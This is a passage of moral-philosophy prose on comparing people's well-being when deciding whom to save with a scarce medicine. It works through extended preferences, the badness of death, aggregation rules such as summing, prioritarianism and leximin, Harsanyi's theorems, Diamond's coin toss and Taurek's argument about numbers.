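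Desire theorists have the most trouble with such comparisons, since they start with a separate ranking for each person. The same problem can arise in comparing two lives that one person might lead. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. Bykvist thinks that which life is better for her depends on how she would feel about each while leading it. This means comparing how much she would like her life as a philosopher with how much she would like her life as a fiddler, and he points out that this requires a further assumption about measurement.

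In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to make such comparisons. He thought that people have ordinary preferences, such as for meat over fish, and also *extended preferences* about being one person or another. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena can also have a preference between being Makena, with Makena's tastes, eating meat, and being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish. Such a ranking covers both lives, so it provides comparisons of levels of well-being. If it also covers gambles, it provides comparisons of differences in well-being.

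Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can have preferences about being Laurence, even though Makena knows this is impossible, because people often have preferences about things they know to be false. Someone who is ill, for example, would rather be well. They also think that beliefs about who one is are familiar. The philosopher John Perry once knew that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar before he realized that he was the one spilling it. If thoughts like "it's me" make sense, preferences about who to be should too.

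The worse problem is that people disagree. Harsanyi thought they would agree if we described the options fully enough. If one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, he said, we have left out the upbringing that produced those tastes. Once we include it, both people would choose alike. John Broome rejected this in *Extended preferences* (1998). In an example of his that Greaves and Lederman use, Olga values understanding above money, and Neil has the opposite priority. Even if Olga is told that she would have had a banker's upbringing and a banker's love of high pay, she still doesn't want to be a banker who loves high pay, because her actual upbringing shaped that preference too. Broome concluded that preferences alone can't support comparisons between people, and he took this to refute the view that all our information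 about well-being comes from preferences.

If there are many extended rankings, perhaps we can combine them. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this runs into a relative of Arrow's theorem, which says roughly that no method of merging individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a handful of modest-looking conditions. They would give up one of the conditions. But a further difficulty, from their 2016 paper, arises even if we have a good method of merging. Suppose that Olga and Neil each have a gift for the career that the other one loves:

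- Olga ranks the lives: Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic, Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker.
- Neil ranks them: Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker, Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic.

A desire theorist must say that Olga is better off as an academic and Neil as a banker, since that is what each wants. Where the two agree, it seems we should follow them, and both rank Olga the banker above Neil the banker and Neil the academic above Olga the academic. Together these rankings form a circle: Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

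We could avoid the circle by requiring rational people to defer to Olga about Olga's life and to Neil about Neil's. Greaves and Lederman couldn't find a good reason for that requirement without unacceptable consequences. On one version, a life is better than another only if no rational person disagrees, so we couldn't say that an educated life is better if even one rational eccentric thought education made life worse. On a stronger version, rational preferences are by definition the ones that match the facts about well-being, so they can't explain those facts.

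They suggest two other routes for desire theorists. One is to accept that some people simply want things more than others do, as we say of two children who both want the last scoop of ice cream. The other is to number the positions in each person's ranking and compare the numbers. In the rescue, the difference between 40 and 20 disappears under the second method, because Ana and Ben each have only two positions, cured or not, and so each would gain exactly one step. A longer list of outcomes might change the answer, but the answer would then depend on which outcomes we thought to list.

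Scanlon would say the rescuer doesn't need the scale. He thinks we have duties to relieve people's pain and distress when we can do so with little sacrifice, but he doesn't think these duties derive from a general duty to promote well-being. If so, she might compare how much pain each patient is in, or how many years the medicine would give each of them. That is sensible, and it makes Robbins's problem smaller, but the choice of measure still isn't neutral. Someone who counts only years has taken the moral view that the rescuer should ignore the quality of those years.

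### How much a newborn, a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old lose

The rescuer is mostly comparing what people lose by dying. Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because by then that person no longer exists. Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, answer that a cancer is bad for a patient before anyone detects it, and that a vaccine does a child good although she doesn't benefit at any particular moment. The standard reply to Epicurus is the *deprivation account*, which holds that death is bad for someone because of the good life it takes away. The simplest way to measure that loss is to subtract the life she has from the longer life she would have had. Ana's 40 and Ben's 20 came from this kind of subtraction.

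This makes the youngest deaths the worst. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts that dying could be worse for a fetus at 28 weeks than for a teenager, and he doubts even more that we have a stronger reason to save the fetus.

McMahan's alternative, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, begins with a thought experiment of Parfit's. A man's body is dying, and a surgeon transplants one half of his brain into each of his two brothers' bodies. The man can't be both of the people who wake up, since there are two of them, yet he seems to have kept most of what he cared about in surviving. Parfit inferred that our self-interested reason to care about the future comes from the ties that usually accompany identity, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, rather than from identity itself. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these ties can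 vary in strength. On McMahan's *time-relative interest account*, the strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on how big the benefit is and on how strongly she is tied to herself at the time she would get it. A newborn has eighty years to lose, but her interest in them is weaker because she has hardly any ties to the person who would live them.

Suppose three patients would each live to 80 if saved, and every year is worth 1. McMahan gives no numbers for the ties, so the weights below are invented. Multiplying by them is just the simplest way to combine the two factors.

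| Patient | Loss on the deprivation account | Average strength of ties | Time-relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 0.7 | 42 |
| 70-year-old | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The deprivation account puts the newborn first, then the 20-year-old, then the 70-year-old. On the other account, the 20-year-old loses by far the most and the newborn comes last, though a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.1 would put her above the 70-year-old. She would need a weight above 0.52 to pass the 20-year-old, and nobody who accepts McMahan's view would give her that much. For two adults like Ana and Ben, it probably doesn't matter which account we use. Campbell (2019) notes in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death* that the two accounts usually agree from young adulthood on, unless the person has a condition like dementia.

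Broome isn't persuaded about infants, because he thinks, looking back, that dying as a baby would have been a great loss to him. He would have missed all the good life he has had since. McMahan answers that if the baby dies, no adult will ever exist whose interest in having survived went unmet. He also thinks that appealing to such an interest proves too much, because we could have the same interest in our parents' not having used contraception.

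Their other exchange matters more for the rescue. Broome argues that McMahan's account, on one reading, ranks lives in a circle. If a life is written as a list of numbers, one for each stage, then (1, −1, 4) is a better life than (1, 1, 1), which is a better life than (1). But someone with weak ties to her last stage may have an interest in dying after the first, so (1) seems better for her than (1, −1, 4). McMahan replies that this last claim is about what she has reason to care about *at that time*, not about which life is better, so there is no circle. He says explicitly that his account measures the interests that a death frustrates, not how much worse the death makes the outcome.

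That is a fair answer, but it has a price when we have to choose whom to save. Campbell imagines two sick newborns, whom I'll call Alex and Bo, and three medicines:

| Medicine | Alex dies at | Bo dies at |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

Y beats X, because Alex gets thirty good years and Bo loses nothing. X beats Z, because giving one newborn eighty years is better than giving another seventy. But if saving someone from death as a young adult takes priority over saving someone from death as a newborn, Z beats Y, since Alex's death at 30 is a greater misfortune than Bo's at birth. The ranking is then circular, and this time it is a ranking of what we ought to do. Campbell thinks we should drop the priority for young adults. McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, maintains that the young adult's death is the greater misfortune.

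He may be right about how great a misfortune each death is and still have no good rule for choosing whom to save. The size of the misfortune depends on when the death happens, and Alex's death at 30 is a serious misfortune only because medicine Y let him live that long. It would be perverse to count that against Y. If we instead add up the years each medicine gives, X gives 80, Y gives 110 and Z gives 70. Each medicine has a single total, so the ranking can't be circular.

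### The happier patient and the utility monster

Both accounts of death also have the awkward result that, of two people with equal years ahead, the happier or healthier one loses more by dying. Suppose two 40-year-olds each have forty years ahead of them. One is cheerful and healthy, and each year adds 1.5 to her life. The other has a painful chronic illness, and each year adds 0.5 to his. She would lose 60 by dying and he would lose 20. If their ties to the future are equally strong, the time-relative account discounts both losses by the same proportion, so hers is still larger. If that settled who gets the medicine, the illness that has already made his life worse would also give him lower priority for treatment.

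In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave an extreme example of the same thought: the utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Suppose a monster is ill and would gain 1,000 from treatment, while Ana would gain 40. Someone who adds up well-being would treat the monster instead of Ana. They would make the same choice if the monster needed the doses of twenty-four patients like Ana, since those patients would gain only 960 together. If the monster's gains never shrank as it received more, they would have to give it everything.

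The man in Robbins's example would be a utility monster if his claim about himself were true. If Ben said he belonged to such a caste, and we believed him and multiplied his numbers by ten, he would get the dose by 430 to 270. Doubts about comparison are useful here, since Ben has no evidence for the claim and an obvious motive for making it, but they don't help if his capacity really is greater. A. C. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* argued for transfers to the poor, but had to allow an exception if the rich were a separate race with a different mental constitution.

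Numbering the positions in everyone's ranking of outcomes would rule out the utility monster, because nobody's best outcome could then be further from their worst than anyone else's. This works only because we decided in advance to count everyone's whole range the same, which may be an attractive idea about equality but isn't something we discovered by measuring the monster's well-being.

I think it is better to admit that the monster would lose more. That is a problem for people who think the biggest loss should always decide who is treated first, but not for leximin. If the monster would have 500 even without treatment, it is the best-off patient in the hospital, so under leximin it goes last, however much it would lose.

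### From a loss to a reason

The claim that one person would lose more than another describes their two lives. It may be hard to establish, and for some pairs of people there may be no fact of the matter, but even when it is true, the rescuer must still decide whom to save. Robbins similarly wrote that even if economists could prove that a policy would increase total satisfaction, they would beg the question if they inferred from that alone that anyone ought to carry it out.

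Solberg and Gamlund list several principles people use to decide who has priority, given what each would lose. Suppose we must choose between saving a thousand infants and a thousand 15-year-olds. The greater-benefit principle favors the infants because they have more years to gain, and the principle that everyone is entitled to a fair share of life favors them because they have had fewer years so far. But some writers give extra priority to people between 15 and 40, and others count what the survivors would do for society. Both approaches favor the teenagers. Solberg and Gamlund don't try to weigh the principles against each other. Only the greater-benefit principle depends directly on how much each patient would lose.

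To justify saving Ana, the rescuer needs at least two further premises. The first is that there is a stronger reason to prevent a greater loss, even when the person who would lose less is worse off. The second is that the rescuer should act on the stronger reason, rather than only give Ana a better chance in a lottery.

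## Adding up well-being, and the other ways to combine it

The rescuer could get the missing premises from a rule for combining Ana's and Ben's well-being into one ranking of outcomes. Most such rules assume what the economist Amartya Sen named *welfarism*, the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off each person is in it, and that raising anyone's well-being makes it better. Two outcomes that give each person the same well-being are then equally good, however else they differ. Suppose a coin toss picks Ana in one outcome, and in another the rescuer picks her because Ben has an annoying accent. If Ana's well-being is 70 and Ben's is 20 in both cases, a welfarist ranks the two outcomes equally.

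Welfarists therefore set aside desert, rights and promises, but they can still disagree about the dose.

### Four rules, one pair of patients

Two of the rules, the utilitarian sum and leximin, are already familiar. Leximin compares the worst-off people first and moves on to the next worst-off only if there is a tie. Prioritarians also add up well-being, but they first put each person's well-being through a *concave* function, one that keeps rising but less and less steeply. A point of well-being then counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The square root is a mild example, and −1/*x* is a strong one.

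| Rule | Ana gets the dose | Ben gets the dose | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of well-being | 70 + 20 = 90 | 30 + 40 = 70 | Ana gets it |
| Sum of square roots | 8.37 + 4.47 = 12.84 | 5.48 + 6.32 = 11.80 | Ana gets it |
| Sum of −1/*x* | −0.014 − 0.050 = −0.064 | −0.033 − 0.025 = −0.058 | Ben gets it |
| Leximin | 20, then 70 | 30, then 40 | Ben gets it |

All four rules are welfarist, and all four rank wasting the dose last. The two prioritarian rules disagree about whom to save. With square roots, Ana's gain is worth 2.89 and Ben's 1.85, but with −1/*x* hers is worth 0.019 and his 0.025. With functions of the form −1/*x*ᵏ, the choice switches from Ana to Ben as *k* rises past about 0.42. So a prioritarian has to decide how much priority the worse-off should get, and she can't derive *k* from a theory of well-being.

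The ranking given by −1/*x* also depends on where the scale has its zero. If we add 20 to all four numbers, the sum still favors Ana and leximin still favors Ben, but −1/*x* now favors Ana, with a total of −0.0361 against −0.0367. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) mentions another concave function, 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, which also works for negative numbers. Moving the zero doesn't change its ranking, though stretching the scale can.

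### From axioms to rules

Economists have tried to choose among such rules by listing conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable ranking should meet, and then proving which rules meet them. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, did this for the sum and for leximin. They imagine a planner who needs a method for turning any set of well-being numbers into a ranking of outcomes. Three of their axioms fit both rules:

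- *Independence.* How two outcomes compare depends only on people's well-being in those two, and not on some other outcome.
- *Pareto.* This is the principle we already have, plus the claim that two outcomes are equally good if they are equally good for everyone.
- *Anonymity.* The ranking stays the same if people trade places, so that Ana has all of Ben's numbers and he has all of hers.

Independence and Pareto together imply welfarism. Suppose the rescuer in the cases of the coin toss and the annoying accent could pick either patient in either way. Saving Ana by coin toss is as good for everyone as saving her on a whim, so by Pareto the two outcomes are equally good. The same is true of Ben. So if saving Ana by coin toss is better than saving Ben by coin toss, saving her on a whim must also be better than saving him on a whim, and how the rescuer chose doesn't affect the ranking. Independence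 extends the argument to outcomes from different cases. Anyone who thinks the whim makes the outcome worse must reject the added half of Pareto or hold that unfair treatment is itself bad for Ben.

The choice between the sum and leximin depends on which comparisons of well-being the planner can make. A version of Arrow's theorem shows that if she can't compare well-being between people at all, the only rule that satisfies independence and Pareto is dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

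Suppose that she can compare gains but not levels. Then adding a fixed amount to all of one person's numbers can't change the ranking. We can now prove that saving Ana is better, with the help of an imaginary outcome, (Ana 50, Ben 40):

1. Subtract 30 from Ana's numbers in (Ana 70, Ben 20) and (Ana 50, Ben 40). They become (Ana 40, Ben 20) and (Ana 20, Ben 40).
2. These are mirror images, so by anonymity they are equally good.
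3. The subtraction couldn't change the ranking, so (Ana 70, Ben 20) and (Ana 50, Ben 40) are equally good too.
4. By Pareto, (Ana 50, Ben 40) is better than (Ana 30, Ben 40). So (Ana 70, Ben 20) is better than (Ana 30, Ben 40).

The same steps work for any two outcomes with different totals, and that gives us the utilitarian rule.

Now suppose that the planner can compare levels of well-being but not gains, so only the order of the numbers can matter. By anonymity, (Ana 30, Ben 40) is as good as (Ana 40, Ben 30), so we can compare (Ana 40, Ben 30) with (Ana 70, Ben 20). Ana is better off than Ben in both outcomes, but the first is better for Ben and the second is better for Ana. If the planner prefers the second, she must prefer the outcome that is better for Ana whenever the four numbers come in the same order, even if Ana would have 41 instead of 40 and Ben would have 0 instead of 39. If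 the planner prefers the first, she must still prefer the outcome that is better for Ben when he would have 21 instead of 20 and Ana would have 22 instead of 1,000. She can't take a position between these two, because she can't tell a big gain from a small one.

To derive leximin for any number of people, d'Aspremont and Gevers add two more axioms. Under *separability*, people whose well-being is the same in every outcome don't affect the ranking. *Minimal equity*, which they say "requires no comments", rules out always siding with the best-off. They describe always siding with the worst-off as extremist, since the worst-off person's interests then outweigh everyone else's combined.

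None of these axioms is part of a theory of well-being. A hedonist can reject anonymity and count her own children's pleasure double without being wrong about what pleasure is or whom it benefits. Restricting comparisons is also a moral choice here, rather than a limit on what we can measure, because we have stipulated that both levels and gains are comparable for Ana and Ben. Someone who knows that Ben is worse off, and still uses a ranking that can't take this into account, has made a moral decision to ignore it. d'Aspremont and Gevers agree that the utilitarian's lack of concern for distribution is built into the axiom about comparisons, and they doubt that a planner who could make one kind of comparison would be unable to make the other.

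Another theorem, first proved by the economist Marcus Fleming in 1952, leads to adding without any restriction on comparisons. It requires at least three people, separability and *continuity*, which is roughly the condition that tiny changes in well-being can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's explanation of the proof, we pick a small benefit to one person as a unit. We then divide everyone else's holdings into steps that each matter morally as much as that unit, and the outcome with more steps is better. Separability guarantees that a step for Bob matters the same however well Cat is doing.

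Leximin fails continuity. Under it, (20, 70) is better than (20, 30), but if we lower the 20 in the first outcome by any amount, the second becomes better. The sum and both prioritarian rules satisfy continuity. In Fleming's theorem, though, we add up moral importance, and the theorem leaves open how much importance a point of well-being has for someone at 20 or at 70.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves splits textbook utilitarianism into three claims: that pleasure is what makes a life go well, that the good is the sum of everyone's well-being, and that we ought to do whatever brings about the most good. The classical utilitarians gave little argument for the second claim. Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but he didn't explain why summing was the right way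 to combine them. In 1955 John Harsanyi offered a reason based on choices under risk.

A *prospect* assigns chances to outcomes, as a coin toss does. A ranking of prospects fits *expected utility theory* if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by the chances, is higher. Harsanyi had three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person fits expected utility theory.
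- The overall ranking of prospects fits it as well.
- *Ex ante Pareto*: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. ("Ex ante" means before we know how things turn out.)

He concluded that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with an example of two people and some fruit, which we can adapt to Ana and Ben. Suppose there is also a weaker drug that only partly cures a patient. For Ana, a partial cure is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a full cure and a 40% chance of death. For Ben, it is as good as a 50% chance of each. If death is 0 and a full cure is 1 on each patient's scale, a partial cure is 0.6 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben.

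On the overall scale, the outcome in which Ana and Ben both die has value 0, and the outcome in which both fully recover has value 1. Let *a* be the value of fully curing Ana while Ben dies, and *b* the value of fully curing Ben while Ana dies. The unknown is *x*, the value of partly curing both.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, both are partly cured on heads and both die on tails. In the second, only Ana is partly cured on heads and only Ben on tails. Each patient has an even chance of a partial cure either way, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good.
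2. Partly curing Ana alone is as good for her as a 60% chance of a full cure, and Ben dies either way. So by ex ante Pareto it is worth 0.6*a*. Partly curing Ben alone is worth 0.5*b*.
3. The first toss is worth half of *x*, and the second is worth half of 0.6*a* plus half of 0.5*b*. They are equal, so *x* = 0.6*a* + 0.5*b*.

The result is a sum of the two patients' utilities with weights *a* and *b*. An egalitarian may object to step 1, because Ana and Ben always end up equal in the first toss and never do in the second, and step 1 implies that this makes no difference.

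The weights are the values of saving Ana alone and of saving Ben alone. The rescuer wants to know which is greater, but she can't work that out from Harsanyi's three premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. So (Ana 70, Ben 20) is as good as (Ana 20, Ben 70), which is possible only if going from 20 to 70 adds as much for Ana as for Ben. The same holds for any two levels, so a single function *u* turns well-being into utility for everyone.

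Equal weights, then, come from impartiality, not from the mathematics of risk. The rescuer still has to know the shape of *u*. Saving Ana is better if *u*(70) − *u*(30) is greater than *u*(40) − *u*(20). This is true if *u* is a straight line and false if *u*(*x*) = −1/*x*.

### What the numbers measure

Sen and, later, the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of gambles, and nothing in the theorem guarantees that they are amounts of well-being. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, two people could each have 5 units of well-being, or one could have 10 and the other none. Total well-being is the same, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has more total utility, 4.47 compared with 3.16. Harsanyi's sum of utilities is then the prioritarian rule.

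The theorem still connects how cautious a person should be with her own well-being to the value of equality between people. If it is wise for her to be cautious, and to prefer 50 for certain to an even chance of 10 or 90, then *u* is concave and a more equal spread between people is better. If she should be neutral about such risks, *u* is a straight line and utilitarians are right. The view that she should be neutral is called *Bernoulli's hypothesis*. Broome pointed out that it is implausible at first sight, since it implies that staking all of one's well-being on double-or-nothing is as good as keeping it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defense, which is that if one attitude to risk has to be right for everybody, neutrality is the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. This is a weak argument, because a mild caution that applied to everybody would be just as uniform.

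Harsanyi never seemed to see the problem. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he accused Sen of proposing to add up utilities while "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Greaves thinks he could have given a better reply. Before anyone worked out how to measure utility with gambles, the word "well-being" may not have referred to an exact quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as much better" had no settled meaning.

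She compares this to boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" might mean twice the length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If well-being is like that, Harsanyi was free to choose gambles as his measure, and Sen could not object that some other measure was truer. Other measures are possible, but they rest on their own assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many people with one condition we would have to help to do as much good as helping one person with another. That method can't be used to defend adding up well-being, because it already assumes that benefits to different people add up.

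Greaves may well be right about the word, but her reply changes what claims about the rescue mean. If gambles define the unit, "Ana would gain twice as much as Ben" is a claim about which risks would be worth taking for each gain, although it sounded like a claim about how much of their lives was at stake. A prioritarian can reject the measure, or accept it and reject ex ante Pareto instead.

To see what rejecting it involves, suppose Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, and Ana, alone on an island, can have a well-being of 49 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 90. The gamble is better for her, since its average is 50. A prioritarian who averages the square roots of the possible outcomes gets 7 for the certain outcome and 6.32 for the gamble, and so must call the gamble worse, although it is better for the only person it affects. The prioritarian can reply that if the gamble goes badly, Ana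 will live a life at 10, and her earlier good odds won't make that life any better. Whether this reply is enough depends on whether we should judge a choice ex ante, by people's prospects, or *ex post*, by how things turn out for them.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise, the one about the overall ranking. Epstein and Segal (1992) describe his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A, or it can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

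If the overall ranking fits expected utility theory, tossing a coin can't be better than giving the good directly to A or B. Giving it to A and giving it to B are equally good. The *independence axiom* of expected utility theory (a different independence from the one above) says that if we mix the same chance of something else into two prospects, the better one stays better, and equally good ones stay equally good. So a mixture of two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. In the equal-stakes version of our rescue, where each patient would have 60 with the dose and 30 without it, giving the dose directly to Ana is as good as tossing a coin.

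Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the axiom applies to social choices as much as to private ones. According to Epstein and Segal, he argued that if artificial lotteries had moral value in themselves, we would have to accept some very counterintuitive policies. Harsanyi (1978) still held this view, describing such principles in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* as "absolutely compelling" for serious policy decisions. His position has some merit, since exactly one person gets the good however the government decides, and the coin doesn't produce any more of it. But calling the axiom compelling doesn't answer a counterexample to it.

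Epstein and Segal think that the coin toss matters, and they work out how an overall ranking could reflect that. They drop the independence axiom for the overall ranking and instead require that if two prospects are equally good overall, but some people do better in one and others in the other, an even toss between the two is better than either. They also require that a toss with chances of ⅓ and ⅔ be as good as one with ⅔ and ⅓. With Pareto and continuity, these axioms lead to a formula that multiplies people's expected utilities together as well as adding them. One example is *p* + *q* + *pq*, where *p* and *q* are A's and B's chances of getting the good. Giving the good to A for certain scores 1, a toss with chances of ⅓ and ⅔ scores 1.22, and a fair toss scores 1.25.

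Suppose the coin lands in A's favor. Under the formula, giving A the good now scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.25, so a government that follows the formula will keep tossing and never give anyone the good. The obvious answer, that B has already had a chance, is surely right, but the formula doesn't include past chances. Diamond's intuition seems to be about what the government owes B, and we may not be able to capture that by ranking prospects. Broome would keep the independence axiom and count unfairness as a harm to the person treated unfairly.

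### Whether adding treats two people as one

Harsanyi first published another argument for utilitarianism in 1953. In it, you choose for the rescuer, knowing that you have an equal chance of turning out to be Ana or Ben, with that person's tastes and fate. If you are neutral about risk, you will choose to save Ana, because average well-being is (70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45 if she is saved and (30 + 40) ÷ 2 = 35 if Ben is.

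John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice*, but he didn't let his choosers use probabilities, and he thought they would pick the option with the best worst result. Here they would save Ben, because the worst result is 30 if they save him and 20 if they save Ana. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, objected that Rawls's rule would "discriminate against the legitimate human needs" of anyone lucky enough to be healthy, talented or well-off. This objection is fair in the case where Ana drops from 1,000 to 22 so that Ben can go from 20 to 21.

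Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarians is about the observer's point of view. As Tenenbaum quotes him, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A sensible person will accept a painful operation for the sake of healthy years later, and those years make up for the pain because she is the one who enjoys them. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this way of choosing from one life to a whole society, as if everyone were a single person. But if Ana gets the dose, her extra years don't make up for anything in Ben's life.

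Tenenbaum points out that the objection relies on the distinction between what is good and what is good for someone. He imagines a fair tax that takes some of Bill's income to help people who are worse off. Bill may agree that this is good, and even be glad to live under a fair system, but he has still made a sacrifice, and nobody else's gain compensates him for it.

Utilitarians have a good answer to part of this. Somebody will lose without compensation whatever the rescuer does. If Ben gets the dose, Ana loses 40, and his survival doesn't compensate her. So uncompensated loss is no reason to favor Ben over Ana, and it is as much an objection to leximin and the prioritarian rules as to the sum.

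Utilitarians also don't have to start from the idea of one big person. Harsanyi's premises are about what is good for each person separately, and he defended ex ante Pareto as a form of individualism in which a state has no interests beyond those of its citizens. A utilitarian can care about Ana and Ben, each for their own sake, and feel torn between them, unlike Connie, who felt as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

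The remaining objection is about justification. Ben may not be satisfied to hear that he would have accepted the gamble if he hadn't known who he was, since he does know, and he never had Ana's chances. The philosopher Lara Buchak has tried to keep the imagined equal chance while avoiding Rawls's objection by giving more weight to people who rank lower in well-being. Under a rule like hers, Ben gets the dose if the worse-off patient counts for more than three times as much as the better-off one. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies that we shouldn't assume the equal chance. The objection also seems stronger when many small gains add up to outweigh one person's great loss, but that problem belongs with the question of numbers.

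### When the totals are equal

In the equal-stakes case, total well-being is 90 whoever gets the dose, so the outcomes tie and a utilitarian may save either patient. The other three rules in the table also give a tie. Any anonymous rule must, because (Ana 60, Ben 30) and (Ana 30, Ben 60) differ only in who has which level of well-being.

This seems right as a judgment of the outcomes, because Ana's life matters as much as Ben's and neither has more to lose. But it is incomplete as advice to the rescuer. If every choice is permitted, she may toss a coin, but she may also save Ana because she likes her face, or sell the dose to the higher bidder, provided the sale itself leaves nobody better or worse off.

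In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders defends the allocation of school places by lottery, which had led to a public outcry in the English city of Brighton and Hove. He argues that when people have equal claims, there is no appropriate ground for choosing among them, and a lottery excludes unjust influences that an auction would allow. It also gives each person an equal chance, as a substitute for the good to which they have equal claims.

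Utilitarians can reply that a rescuer who sells medicine or picks favorites will do harm in the long run, by encouraging bribes or making patients afraid. That is probably true in real hospitals, and it is a good reason to have a rule. But we assumed that the choice affects nobody else, and picking Ana for her face still seems to wrong Ben. If it does, the utilitarian rule is incomplete, because equal totals don't settle how the rescuer should choose.

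The tie is also easy to break. Suppose Ana would have 61 with the dose instead of 60, because she would enjoy a few more pleasant afternoons. By Pareto, (Ana 61, Ben 30) is better than (Ana 60, Ben 30), which is exactly as good as (Ana 30, Ben 60). So saving Ana is now better, and if the rescuer must always bring about the better outcome, she may no longer toss a coin. This argument doesn't add up well-being, so it also holds for leximin and the prioritarian rules. Anyone who thinks a few pleasant afternoons shouldn't deprive Ben of his whole chance of living has to deny either that the two original rescues were exactly equally good or that the rescuer must always choose the better outcome.

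## Whether it matters how many people are saved

A few pleasant afternoons were enough to break the tie between Ana and Ben, and another person's life adds far more to one side. In the one-against-five case, each of the six patients would have a well-being of 30 without the medicine and 60 with it, so total well-being is 330 if the five get it and 210 if the one does. Leximin and both prioritarian rules also favor the five, and most people would agree without calculating.

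John Taurek disagreed, arguing in a 1977 article that a rescuer with no special obligations to anyone doesn't have to save the five, and that the size of each group shouldn't influence her at all.

### David and the five strangers

Taurek first addresses people who think we ought to save the five because five deaths are worse than one, but who would let him give the whole drug to David, someone he knows and likes. He thinks these judgments are inconsistent. Liking David doesn't make David's death worse. It doesn't create a duty to David either, since Taurek would then have to save him, and he claims only that he may. The remaining possibility is that a personal preference cancels a duty to five dying people. But if the five had signed a contract for the drug, or were soldiers and Taurek was their army doctor, nobody would think he could let them die because he preferred David. Taurek concludes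 that there was never a duty to save the five.

This argument overlooks that some duties give way to preferences more easily than others. A woman may buy a friend a wedding present with money that would do more good at a hospital, but not with money she owes the hospital. The duty to save more strangers rather than fewer could be one that gives way easily. Still, anyone who claims this has to explain how such a slight attachment can decide whether five people live.

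Taurek has a different argument for people who think it would be wrong to save David. Suppose the drug belongs to David. Surely he may take it himself, and the five would be murderers if they took it from him by force. Taurek then claims that if David may choose the outcome that is best for him, anyone else without special obligations may choose it for him. *Taurek's Three Arguments* compares the helper to an accomplice. If David does nothing wrong by saving himself, he and a helper do nothing wrong by saving him together. So a rescuer may save David and has no duty to save the five.

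Parfit tests this principle on a choice between saving one stranger's arm and another stranger's life. Taurek thinks the first stranger, if the choice were his, would be permitted to save his own arm. On Taurek's principle, we may then save it for him and let the other man die. Taurek accepts this. He says he wouldn't expect anyone to give up an arm to save Taurek's life, and he suspects that people who object half believe they ought to give up their own arms in such a case.

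Most readers will probably reject the principle instead. The stranger would lose his own arm, and his right to refuse such a great sacrifice doesn't have to extend to bystanders who aren't making one. *Numbers without aggregation* (Henning 2023) finds a similar gap in the argument about David's drug. David owns the drug and also needs it to live. A rescuer who owns it but doesn't need it has a much weaker case for deciding alone who gets it.

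### The coin

Taurek says that if all six people were strangers to him, he would toss a coin and give the drug to the five on heads and to the one on tails. Each person then has an even chance of surviving. On average three people survive, rather than the five he could have saved for certain. He would also toss a coin if there were fifty people instead of five.

His reason is that a death matters to him because of what the person who dies will lose, and that loss is no greater when four or forty-nine others die too. So he compares David's loss with each other person's, one at a time, and finds that no one has more to lose.

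Philosophers disagree about whether Taurek thinks the rescuer *must* toss the coin. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, reads him as defending a principle that we should toss it, because that is the only way to treat everyone with equal concern. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, thinks this is a misreading. Taurek writes that he *would* toss a coin, and elsewhere he carefully distinguishes what he would do from what morality requires. A duty to toss coins would also fit badly with his arguments, since nobody thinks David has to give five strangers an even chance before he takes his own medicine. According to Kamm, Taurek became interested in the problem while dealing with a conflict among his children. Doggett points out that a parent in that position doesn't have to give each child an equal chance, and does nothing wrong by playing eeny-meeny-miney-moe.

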